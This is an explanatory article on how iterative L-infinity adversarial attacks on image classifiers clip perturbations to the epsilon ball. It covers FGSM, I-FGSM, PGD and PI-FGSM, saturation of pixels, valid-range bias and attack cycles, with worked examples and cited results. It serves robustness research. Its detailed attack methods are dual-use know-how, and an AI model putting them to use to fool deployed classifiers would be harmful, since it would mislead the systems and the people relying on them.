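# Clipping to the epsilon ball in iterative L-infinity attacks, and what happens to the clipped excess

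## The epsilon ball, the sign step and the clip

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For an image classifier, which labels pictures, the alteration is a set of small changes to pixel values that a person would barely notice. These changes can still work after the picture is printed and photographed. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered pictures and photographed the prints with a phone, and a classifier still mislabelled a large share of the photographs.

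The attacked image minus the clean image is the perturbation, written $\delta$. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 of them. Attacks treat each number separately, and writers in the field often say "pixel" for one such number. Someone who could change them without limit could simply swap in a different picture, so researchers impose a bound. The L-infinity bound caps the largest single change:

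$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon .$$

The images that satisfy it form the epsilon ball around the clean image $x$. In mathematics, a ball is everything within a given distance of a point. This one is shaped like a box, because each pixel may take any value from $x_i-\epsilon$ to $x_i+\epsilon$, regardless of the other pixels. A common choice of $\epsilon$ is 16 on the 0–255 scale, or 16/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use it throughout their benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. The bound sets no separate limit on the total change, so all 150,528 numbers may move by 16 at once. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, object that a small change to every pixel is unrealistic in practice. The bound has stayed in use, partly because it is easy to compute with.

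Iterative L-infinity attacks build the perturbation in small steps. A step can carry some pixels out of the ball, and the attacker then clips each one to the nearest allowed value. The attacker usually discards the excess. In *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed PI-FGSM, an attack that passes the excess to neighbouring pixels instead.

### Attackers, victims and success rates

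In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and gradients (the derivatives of the model's error with respect to each pixel). In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't have the victim model, so they make the adversarial image on a surrogate model they do have and hope that it also fools the victim. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for one particular label. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, pushed images towards the class that the classifier rated least likely, which produces errors such as a dog labelled as an airplane.

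The success rate of an untargeted attack is the share of adversarial images that the victim model mislabels. Papers on defences tend to report the complement, accuracy under attack. The victim also mislabels some clean images, which inflates the success rate, so comparisons between papers need to account for whether each one removes these errors. Gao and colleagues subtract the clean error for one group of robust models, which makes their figures for that group look very low beside the others.

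Victim models differ in how they were trained or defended. Normally trained models are trained only on clean images; Gao and colleagues use five, including Inception v3 and ResNet-152. Adversarial training adds adversarial images to the training data. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found that a model trained against one-step attacks on itself learned to make those attacks weak, but remained vulnerable to adversarial images transferred from other models. They proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial images made on other fixed, already trained models, so the model being trained cannot affect how strong those images are.

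Feature-denoising models combine adversarial training with modules inside the network that clean up its intermediate representations. Gao and colleagues label three models "feature denoising", but one of them is a ResNet-152 baseline without the denoising modules.

Purification defences modify the input image without changing the classifier. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) counts random resizing and padding, JPEG-based compression and learned denoisers among them. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) appears often in the literature, and *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) lists it as a defence that transforms the input. Wang and colleagues test HGD and two other purifiers, NRP and DiffPure, alongside an adversarially trained model and randomised smoothing,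 which classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label.

### One sign step

Let $J(x,y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer for image $x$ moves away from the true label $y$. An untargeted attacker wants the image in the epsilon ball with the largest loss. For a deep network nobody can solve that problem directly, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss by its linear approximation around the clean image. With $g = \nabla_x J(x,y)$ for the gradient,

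$$J(x+\delta,y) \approx J(x,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Only the sum depends on $\delta$. The bound lets each $\delta_i$ vary on its own between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, so the attacker can maximise the sum term by term. A term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the sign of $g_i$ and the greatest permitted size. That gives $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, and the whole attack is one line:

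$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. The predicted gain in loss is $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves exactly as far as one with a huge gradient, which looks wasteful until one recalls that the bound puts no price on the total: the small contribution comes free. (Where the gradient is exactly zero, so is the sign, and the pixel stays put.)

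The L-infinity limit lets every input value change by up to $\epsilon$, so many small effects can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear model with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, whose output the sign perturbation shifts by $\epsilon m n$. With $m = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 16/255$ and the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 RGB image, the shift is about 94. Random noise of the same size per pixel has an expected effect of zero, because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average.

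For logistic regression, the sign perturbation is the worst case in the epsilon ball. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$, with pixels on a 0–1 scale. A deep network is only roughly linear, and only near the point where the gradient is computed, but FGSM uses that one gradient to take a step of the full size $\epsilon$.

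### Many small steps

The obvious repair is to take a short step, recompute the gradient and go again. Kurakin and colleagues did this with what they called the basic iterative method, now usually I-FGSM. It starts at the clean image, $x^0 = x$, and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^t,y)\big)\big\}.$$

The expression inside the braces is a sign step, which moves every pixel by the same amount $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 on the 0–255 scale and the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon+4$ and $1.25\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 16$ that makes 20 steps, so if a pixel's gradient never changed sign, the steps would add up to a change of 20, and clipping would limit it to 16.

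Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. They write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^t,y)\big)\big),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for projection, the operation of returning a point to the nearest point of the allowed set. Despite the "descent" in its name, the attack climbs the loss. The update is the same as that of I-FGSM. What usually differs is the start, which in PGD is a random point of the ball, and that allows restarts. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found final losses tightly bunched, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find much better maxima.

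PGD also tends to use steps that add up to far more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 inside a ball of $\epsilon = 8$, and tested with as many as 20 such steps. Much of the transfer literature uses steps that add up to no more than $\epsilon$. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) gives two ways to respect the bound, either clipping or setting $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With the second choice, an attack that starts at the clean image can reach the edge of the ball but never cross it. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, therefore write I-FGSM without a clip, and note that PGD needs one because its start is random and its step size can be chosen freely. Most papers keep the clip in the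 formula for I-FGSM even where it has no effect.

Extra steps make an attack stronger when the attacker has white-box access to the model. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. When adversarial images are transferred to a different model, however, FGSM can outperform its iterative version, I-FGSM. Wang and colleagues made adversarial images on a ResNet-50, which I-FGSM fooled 99.6% of the time and FGSM 49.2%. On a VGG-16 that was not used to make the images, I-FGSM succeeded 36.5% of the time and FGSM 54.6%. Defences lower the transfer success of I-FGSM further. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, I-FGSM images made on Inception v3 fooled that model every time, but they fooled a normally trained Inception v4 29.6% of the time and an ensemble adversarially trained Inception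 v3 11.7% of the time. Gao and colleagues designed PI-FGSM to address this gap.

### Why projection onto the ball is clipping

Projection sounds like a more sophisticated operation than cutting off whatever sticks out. For the L-infinity ball the two are identical. Let $v$ be the proposed image, the result of a sign step before any correction. Its Euclidean projection is the allowed image $z$ with the smallest squared distance to $v$:

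$$\min_z \sum_i (z_i - v_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad l_i \le z_i \le u_i \ \text{ for every } i .$$

For the ball alone, $l_i = x_i-\epsilon$ and $u_i = x_i+\epsilon$. No term of the sum involves two pixels, and neither does any constraint. The problem therefore falls apart into one tiny problem per pixel, as Croce and Hein point out: find the number in an interval that lies closest to a given number. If $v_i$ is inside the interval, the answer is $v_i$; if it is outside, the answer is the nearer end. In symbols,

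$$z_i = \max\{l_i, \min\{v_i, u_i\}\},$$

which is the clip.

Clipping to an L-infinity ball treats each pixel separately, but projection onto an L2 or L1 ball does not. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) gives the projection formulas side by side. Suppose an image has only two pixels and the proposed perturbation is (18, 3). With an L-infinity bound of 16, clipping gives (16, 3), and the second pixel is unaffected. An L2 bound of 16 limits the ordinary length of the perturbation, so projection shrinks both values by the same factor, to roughly (15.8, 2.6). An L1 bound of 16 limits the sum of the absolute changes, so projection subtracts the same amount from both, which leaves (15.5, 0.5). Under the L2 and L1 bounds, the first pixel's overshoot reduces the change to the second, and none of the three projections adds the excess to another pixel.

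A real image must also stay within the range of valid pixel values, 0 to 255 or, after scaling, 0 to 1. That adds a second interval per pixel, and a point has to lie in both. On the 0–1 scale the limits become

$$l_i = \max(0,\, x_i-\epsilon), \qquad u_i = \min(1,\, x_i+\epsilon),$$

and the formula for $z_i$ stands as before. Kurakin and colleagues build both limits into their clip from the outset. Programs often clip to the ball first and to the valid range afterwards, and the result is the same, because the clean value $x_i$ lies in both intervals and they must overlap. With an L2 ball the shortcut is less safe: Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, say of projecting in sequence only that it at least finds an allowed point.

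The valid range makes the box lopsided for very bright and very dark pixels. A pixel with clean value 250 and $\epsilon = 16$ can range from 234 to 255, so its largest upward perturbation is 5. If a saturated pixel is one whose perturbation equals $\pm\epsilon$, this pixel can reach its upper limit without being saturated.

### The residual

What the clip removes is the residual, the proposed point minus the clipped point:

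$$r_i = v_i - z_i .$$

With $\epsilon = 16$, suppose a mid-brightness pixel has a current perturbation of 14 and takes an upward sign step of 4. The proposed perturbation is 18, the clip returns 16, and the residual is 2. A downward step would have given a perturbation of 10 and a residual of zero. A pixel with clean value 250 can also leave a residual. If its current perturbation is 4, an upward step of 4 proposes the value 258, the clip returns 255, and the residual is 3.

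I-FGSM and PGD then discard the residual. The next step starts from 16, with no record that the last one would have reached 18, and none of the residual passes to neighbouring pixels. Those pixels may well move at the next step, but only because of a new gradient, which the attacker computes at the clipped image. Gao and colleagues observe that raising the step size does not help, because the clip then removes more.

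In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) added a per-pixel cap to attacks with an L1 budget. They note that clipping a finished perturbation to the cap discards part of it without letting the attack move that part to other pixels. Projecting after every step instead preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attack's success. Pixels share the L1 budget, so one pixel can use an amount that another cannot. In the L-infinity ball, each pixel has a separate limit of $\epsilon$, so no pixel can use the excess clipped from another.

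To move the residual to neighbouring pixels, an attacker must therefore add a separate operation to the update. PI-FGSM does this and still clips at the end of every step.

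## Which pixels reach the bound, and when

PI-FGSM collects the excess from pixels that cross the bound. In attacks that use sign steps, these are the pixels whose gradient keeps the same sign from one step to the next. They aren't necessarily the pixels with the largest gradients, because a sign step ignores the size of the gradient.

### Sign agreement and gradient size

Suppose two attacks each take five steps from the clean image with $\epsilon = 16$, and four of the pixels have the gradients in the table below. In a real attack the gradients would depend on the earlier steps, but here they are fixed in advance so that only the update rule differs. One attack uses sign steps with $\alpha = 4$, and the other moves each pixel by twice its raw gradient. Both clip after every step.

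| Pixel | Gradient at steps 1 to 5 | Perturbation, sign steps | Perturbation, raw-gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 16 | 12, 16, 16, 16, 16 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 16 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 |
| C | 9, −9, 9, −9, 9 | 4, 0, 4, 0, 4 | 16, −2, 16, −2, 16 |
| D | 1, 1, −1, 1, 1 | 4, 8, 4, 8, 12 | 2, 4, 2, 4, 6 |

With sign steps, pixels A and B both reach the bound at the fourth step, although A's gradient is sixty times B's. Pixel C has the largest gradient but never gets past 4. A single step in the wrong direction sets pixel D back by two steps, because it needs another step to make up for it.

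With raw-gradient steps, pixel C reaches the bound on the first step and A on the second, while D and B stay well inside it. This matches the common view that pixels with larger gradients reach the bound first, at least for this kind of attack.

The residuals also differ between sign steps and raw-gradient steps. Under sign steps, A and B each propose a perturbation of 20 at the fifth step and leave a residual of 4. A sign step that starts inside the ball leaves a residual of at most $\alpha$, so the residual doesn't reflect the size of the gradient. Under raw-gradient steps, A leaves a residual of 8 at the second step and 12 at each later one, and a larger gradient would leave more.

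Gradient size can still affect saturation indirectly. Each gradient changes as the image changes, and a small change can flip the sign of a gradient close to zero. For example, a shift of −0.2 would flip the sign of pixel B's gradient but not pixel A's. Pixels with large gradients may therefore saturate more often in practice, but only to the extent that their gradients change sign less often.

The choice between sign and magnitude affects where the attack saturates, as pixels B and C show. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) treats the choice as an empirical one and states that it matters little in high dimensions. That may well be true of how often an attack succeeds.

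### How the step size decides the matter

Take an attack of $T$ steps that starts at the clean image and uses $\alpha = \epsilon/T$. If $k$ of a pixel's $T$ signs are positive, its final perturbation is

$$\delta_i = \frac{\epsilon}{T}\,(2k - T).$$

When an attack starts at the clean image and takes $T$ steps of size $\epsilon/T$, the clip to the ball never changes a pixel, and a pixel reaches the bound only if all $T$ of its gradient signs are the same. With ten steps, one opposite sign leaves the pixel $0.8\epsilon$ from its original value.

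How far would a pixel get if its signs were as random as coin tosses? For $T = 10$ there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally likely sequences of signs. The surplus of one sign over the other is 10 in 2 of them, 8 in 20, 6 in 90, 4 in 240, 2 in 420 and zero in the remaining 252. The average surplus is therefore

$$\frac{2\cdot 10 + 20\cdot 8 + 90\cdot 6 + 240\cdot 4 + 420\cdot 2}{1{,}024} = \frac{2{,}520}{1{,}024} \approx 2.46 ,$$

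and since each unit of surplus is worth $\epsilon/10$, the mean size of the perturbation is about $0.246\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 16$ that is just under 4. Only two sequences in 1,024 end at the bound, which comes to roughly 294 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 picture. More steps make it worse: for large $T$ the mean size is close to $\epsilon\sqrt{2/(\pi T)}$, or $0.08\epsilon$ for a hundred steps.

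Real gradients are not coin tosses, but even fairly steady ones often fail the requirement that every sign agree. If each sign matched the pixel's usual direction 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 35% of pixels would saturate in ten steps ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). At 99%, about 90% would.

With larger steps, a pixel needs fewer agreeing steps to reach the bound. When $\alpha = \epsilon/4$, four steps in the same direction take it from the clean value to the bound, and the clip removes all of a fifth. A pixel can also reach the bound after changing direction along the way. It now has nine possible positions, from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$ in steps of $\epsilon/4$, and an outward step from either end leaves it in place. The second row of the table below comes from counting the 1,024 sequences again, this time with the clip applied at every step. The same method gives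 the other rows.

| Step size $\alpha$ | Agreeing steps needed from the clean image | Share at $\pm\epsilon$ after ten random signs | Mean size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon/10$ | 10 | 0.2% | $0.25\epsilon$ |
| $\epsilon/4$ | 4 | 23% | $0.51\epsilon$ |
| $\epsilon/2$ | 2 | 43% | $0.59\epsilon$ |
| $\epsilon$ | 1 | 67% | $0.67\epsilon$ |

The share of saturated pixels rises from almost none to two thirds across these rows. Only the step size causes this increase, since the model stays the same and the signs are pure noise in every row. This is one reason the enlarged steps of PI-FGSM produce so much excess to redistribute.

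The settings of Kurakin and colleagues leave relatively little room for steps in the wrong direction. They used a rule of thumb to choose enough iterations to reach the edge of the ball while keeping the amount of computation manageable. At $\epsilon = 16$, they used 20 steps of size 1, so a pixel can take two steps in the wrong direction and still finish at the bound, provided enough steps in the right direction follow.

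A random start changes how many steps a pixel needs to reach the bound. A pixel that starts at $-\epsilon$ must move $2\epsilon$, the full width of the ball, to reach the upper bound, while one that starts near $+\epsilon$ may need only one step. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019), Wang, Ma and colleagues note that 12 steps of $\epsilon/6$ in the same direction reach the surface of the ball from any starting point. With a random start, setting $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ no longer prevents clipping. If all of a pixel's signs are positive, its steps add up to $\epsilon$, so it overshoots whenever it started above its clean value.

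### The condition at a maximum

So far we have taken the gradient signs as given. Whether they agree in a real attack depends on the loss, but if the attack has reached a maximum of the loss within the epsilon ball, we can say what the signs must look like.

Leave the valid pixel range aside for the moment. A pixel strictly between its limits can move either way. If its gradient were not zero, a small move in the direction of the gradient would raise the loss, and the image would not be at a maximum. A pixel at $+\epsilon$ can only move down. A negative gradient there would mean that a small reduction raises the loss, so the gradient has to be positive or zero. At $-\epsilon$ the same argument runs the other way. With $g$ for the gradient at the attacked image,

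$$g_i = 0 \ \text{ if } |\delta_i| < \epsilon, \qquad g_i\,\delta_i \ge 0 \ \text{ if } |\delta_i| = \epsilon .$$

The gradient is zero at an interior pixel, and at a saturated pixel it is either zero or points out of the ball. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since other flat points of the loss can also satisfy it.

Under sign steps, a pixel at the bound stays there as long as its gradient points outward, because each step moves it $\alpha$ past the bound and the clip returns it to the same value. An interior pixel moves by a full $\alpha$ at every step unless its gradient is exactly zero, so it tends to jump back and forth across its best value, sometimes in a regular cycle. Pixel C does this in the example above.

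Wang, Ma and colleagues turned the condition into a number. They ask how much the loss could still rise, according to its linear approximation at the current image $x^k$, if the attacker could jump to any other point of the ball:

$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle x' - x^k,\, g\rangle .$$

To solve this, write $x' - x^k$ as $(x' - x) - \delta$. The first part is a fresh perturbation, and as in FGSM the best choice for it is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which contributes $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. The second part doesn't depend on $x'$. So

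$$c(x^k) = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle \delta, g\rangle ,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradients. They call this measure the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC.

In the formula, each pixel contributes $|g_i|$ times its distance from the end of its interval that the gradient favours. After their fifth sign step, the four pixels A to D have perturbations of 16, 16, 4 and 12. If their next gradients are 6, 0.1, −9 and 1, A and B are already at the favoured end and contribute nothing. D is 4 short of the bound and contributes $1 \times 4 = 4$. C would have to go from 4 to −16, so it contributes $9 \times 20 = 180$. The total is 184, nearly all of it from C, whose gradient keeps changing sign.

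Wang, Ma and colleagues list two ways for the measure to reach zero: the gradient is zero at every pixel, or every pixel is at the end of its allowed range that its gradient points toward. The measure is also zero if some pixels meet the first condition and the rest meet the second, because a pixel's contribution is never negative and is zero whenever its gradient or remaining distance is zero. This mixture is more plausible for a deep network.

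They also checked that the measure tracks the strength of an attack. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, using steps of $\epsilon/4$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, then attacked the test images in the same way and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC value. The network had lower accuracy and higher loss on groups with lower FOSC. On 20 randomly chosen images, FOSC fell steadily towards zero during the attack, while the loss levelled off at quite different values from image to image. FOSC is therefore a better guide than the loss to whether an attack has finished, since nobody knows in advance how high the loss of a particular image can go.

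Sign agreement and FOSC are connected. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), a study of a variant of adversarial training, analyzes a toy case with a single input value and steps that add up to more than $\epsilon$. If FOSC is still above zero at the end, the steps can't all have pointed the same way. This is nearly obvious with one pixel, but with many it gives a reason to read a high FOSC value as a sign that the gradient keeps changing direction, as it would on a rugged loss surface.

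The formula needs a correction for real images because it treats the whole epsilon ball as allowed and ignores the valid pixel range. A pure white pixel with a positive gradient can't get any brighter, but the formula still counts $\epsilon|g_i|$ for it, as if it could move the full distance. The formula can therefore give a value above zero even when an attack that respects the valid range has reached a true maximum. Measuring the remaining distance to each pixel's actual limit, which is zero for the white pixel, corrects this.

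### How many pixels saturate in practice

The condition allows anything from no saturated pixels to all of them, but there is a theoretical reason to expect many. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), Moon, An and Song point out that maximising a linear loss over the epsilon ball is a linear programme, whose solution lies at a corner of the ball, where every pixel is at $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The argument is exact for FGSM, which uses one fixed linear approximation. It is only suggestive for PGD, because the gradient changes between steps and can reach zero inside the ball.

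Moon and colleagues ran PGD until it converged against an adversarially trained wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale, and plotted a histogram of the perturbation values. They describe the result as lying mostly on the corners of the epsilon ball and report a similar result for ImageNet. They don't give a percentage or state how many steps PGD took to converge.

Their attack provides some indirect evidence. It searches only corners, flipping blocks of pixels between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ and keeping the flips that help. It uses the model's output scores but not its gradients. On the same kind of CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 48.0% of images, against 47.2% for PGD with 20 steps of size 2. In a separate comparison on 100 images, a local search over the corners reached a slightly higher loss than PGD. If good perturbations needed many interior pixels, a search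 confined to corners should have done worse. The attack did worse than PGD on ImageNet with $\epsilon = 0.01$ on the 0–1 scale, 81.3% against 99.5%, but it was also limited to 10,000 model queries, so the gap may reflect the limited search.

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 adversarial examples made at $\epsilon = 4/255$ with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks built largely on PGD. On CIFAR-10, 70.43% of the perturbation values were at $\pm\epsilon$. On ImageNet, 42.23% were, and the rest were spread fairly evenly over the smaller sizes. The paper cites only the CIFAR-10 figure to justify restricting its search to $\pm\epsilon$, although more than half of the ImageNet values were smaller in magnitude.

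These figures are for AutoAttack, and Wang, Chang and colleagues don't name the attacked model beside them. Percentages for plain PGD that come with the model, $\epsilon$ and number of steps are hard to find in the literature. Any such count is also hard to interpret without the step size. If the steps had random signs, 43% of pixels would be at the bound with a step size of $\epsilon/2$ and 67% with a step size of $\epsilon$, close to the two measured shares. AutoAttack's main component adjusts its step size as it runs, so no row of that table is a baseline for it, and a high share alone can't show that the gradient signs were consistent across steps.

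In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) observe that successful L-infinity perturbations usually have values of $\pm\epsilon$ in all components, except at pixels where the valid range interferes. They give no count, and the AutoAttack figures suggest that "all" is too strong for gradient-based attacks. Their own attack saturates every component by construction. It starts from vertical stripes of $\pm\epsilon$, then repeatedly picks a square and adds $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ to it in each colour channel. A pixel at $+\epsilon$ that receives $-2\epsilon$ lands on $-\epsilon$, and one that receives $+2\epsilon$ goes to $3\epsilon$ and is clipped back to $+\epsilon$, so each update leaves the pixel at one bound or the other. The attack keeps each change that lowers the model's margin for the correct class.

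Olivier and Raj (2023) also consider only corners in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, where they measure how many successful perturbations surround an image. They argue that strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use their whole perturbation budget. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that these attacks reach corners, because an L-infinity perturbation uses its whole budget as soon as one pixel reaches $\epsilon$, while a corner requires every pixel to reach it.

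The evidence supports the claim that a large share of pixels reach the bound, but not that nearly all do. The share depends on the images, the model and especially the step size, so a count from one attack doesn't reliably predict the count from another.

### Bright and dark pixels

The valid range also stops some pixels short of $\epsilon$. In the extreme case, a white pixel can only get darker and a black pixel can only get brighter. Skies, studio backgrounds and deep shadows contain many pixels close to one end of the range.

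Clipping to the valid pixel range biases the perturbation of white and black pixels. In the earlier example of ten random sign steps of $\epsilon/10$, with $\epsilon = 16$, a pixel of medium brightness ends up above its clean value as often as below, so its perturbation averages zero. A white pixel loses every upward step that starts from 255 but keeps its downward steps in full, so its perturbation averages about $-0.21\epsilon$, or −3.3. A black pixel averages +3.3. These biases appear even though the clip to the epsilon ball never binds at that step size. They grow with larger steps. With steps of $\epsilon/4$ and a long enough run, the average for a white pixel approaches −8.

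The perturbation therefore tends to darken very bright parts of the picture and brighten very dark ones. When displayed as an image, it looks like a faint photographic negative of the original, even if its signs were chosen at random.

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied whether perturbations contain shapes that people can recognise. They averaged perturbations of the same picture over 270 models, with ten noisy copies of the picture for each model. Averaging cancels noise but preserves a one-sided bias, and clipping to the valid pixel range biases perturbations in bright areas towards negative values. Because they multiplied the result by −1 for display, those areas would have appeared bright just because of the clipping, so they did not clip to the valid range. For a photograph of a lemon they show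 both versions, and the clipped one has brighter colours and outlines closer to the original.

The resemblance remained without the clip. People shown the unclipped averages from I-FGSM by Menn and colleagues picked the right class out of 20 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Untargeted attacks evidently tend to subtract the object's features. But ordinary clipped perturbations combine this effect with that of clipping, and someone looking at the picture cannot tell how much each contributes.

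Clipping to the valid range can also roughen a perturbation. *SmoothFool* (2019) describes attacks that make smooth perturbations, in which neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts. Ordinary clipping cuts each pixel separately, so a smooth patch becomes uneven where some of its pixels hit 0 or 255 and their neighbours do not.

Clipping to the valid pixel range usually affects the strength of an L-infinity attack much less than its appearance, because it can remove only a small amount from any one pixel. It can weaken attacks that concentrate their change on a few pixels far more. *SparseFool* (2018) reports that one such method fooled a classifier almost 100% of the time by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, and that clipping the finished images to the range 0 to 255 cut its success to 13%.

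## How repeated clipping steers a multi-step attack

Because the attacker computes each new gradient at the clipped image, every clip affects the steps that follow it.

### A shorter step in a different direction

Suppose an image has $n$ pixel values, and at some step only a share $p$ of them can move. The rest are at the bound with gradients that point outward. The sign step proposes a change of $\alpha$ in every value, which has Euclidean length $\alpha\sqrt{n}$. After the clip, only $pn$ values have changed, so the actual length is $\alpha\sqrt{pn}$. The angle $\theta$ between the proposed step and the actual one satisfies

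$$\cos\theta = \sqrt{p}.$$

If three quarters of the pixels are stuck, the actual step is half as long as the proposed one and points 60 degrees away from it.

Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) prove in *Adversarial flows* that the clipped sign step is still optimal for the linear approximation of the loss: no other image within $\alpha$ of the current one and within $\epsilon$ of the clean one gives a larger predicted rise. The reason is the same as for FGSM, except that each pixel must now stay within both limits. The predicted rise is $\alpha$ times the sum of $|g_i|$ over the pixels that can still move, so it falls as more pixels saturate.

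The loss should therefore climb quickly and then flatten. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on a small network for Fashion-MNIST. With steps of $\epsilon/4$, the mean loss levelled off before the last step. This matches the expected pattern, but Durgule did not count saturated pixels, and the loss would also flatten near a maximum inside the ball.

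The same recordings suggest that saturation is faster in some models than in others. At the first step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for a network trained against attacks of $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.20 for one trained against $\epsilon = 0.2$, where 1 means the gradients point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The larger turn in the second network probably changes the signs of many gradient components, which would delay saturation.

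### No memory at the bound

If $\epsilon = 16$, $\alpha = 4$ and a pixel's gradient points upward for fourteen steps, the first four steps bring the perturbation to the bound and the other ten have no effect. If the gradient then points downward once, the perturbation drops to 12, just as it would if it had only now reached 16.

The path would be different if the attacker kept an unclipped running sum of the steps and clipped only a copy of it to make the image. After fourteen upward steps, the sum would be 56. Ten downward steps would bring it back to 16, and the eleventh would move the pixel off the bound. PI-FGSM keeps such an unclipped sum.

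Which behaviour is better depends on how reliable old gradients are. They were computed on earlier images, so if the loss gradient has changed direction since then, a pixel that leaves the bound at once is following better information. If the gradient is only fluctuating, leaving at once does little harm. A pixel whose gradient points outward at a random 90% of steps still spends about 89% of a long attack at the bound, because the next outward step usually puts it back.

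Clipping can also erase the effect of PGD's random start. If a pixel starts at 3.7 in one run and −1.2 in another, its values differ at first. Once both runs have hit the upper bound, the pixel can only take the values 16, 12, 8 and so on in either run. Two restarts can therefore reach the same image, after which they follow the same path.

### Cycles

With steps of $\epsilon/4$ from the clean image, each pixel value has nine possible positions, so the attack can reach only a finite number of images, and a long enough run must revisit one. In plain PGD, the next image depends only on the current one, so after a revisit the attack repeats the same sequence of images. With 150,528 values per image, the number of possible images is far too large for this argument alone to explain why cycles matter in practice. Cycles appear much sooner because the clip holds most of the pixels still.

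Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, illustrate this with a two-pixel picture in which the nearest adversarial image lies just outside the ball. To put numbers on it, let $\epsilon = 16$ and $\alpha = 4$, let the perturbation at that outside point be (20, 2), and let the loss rise towards it from every side. PGD then goes through these perturbations:

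$$(0,0) \to (4,4) \to (8,0) \to (12,4) \to (16,0) \to (16,4) \to (16,0) \to \cdots$$

The first pixel reaches the bound and leaves a residual of 4 at every later step. The second pixel jumps back and forth across its best value of 2, so the attack never reaches the best allowed perturbation, (16, 2).

After each step, Doldo and colleagues check whether the model mislabels the image, and stop with a success if it does. Otherwise, they check for a cycle by looking up the perturbation in a list of all earlier ones. If it is there, they stop with a failure, because every image in the cycle has already failed to fool the model. If it is new, they add it to the list. To save memory, they store a short code computed from each perturbation instead of the perturbation itself. Stopping early doesn't change the measured accuracy under attack if the model is deterministic and the attack has no momentum.

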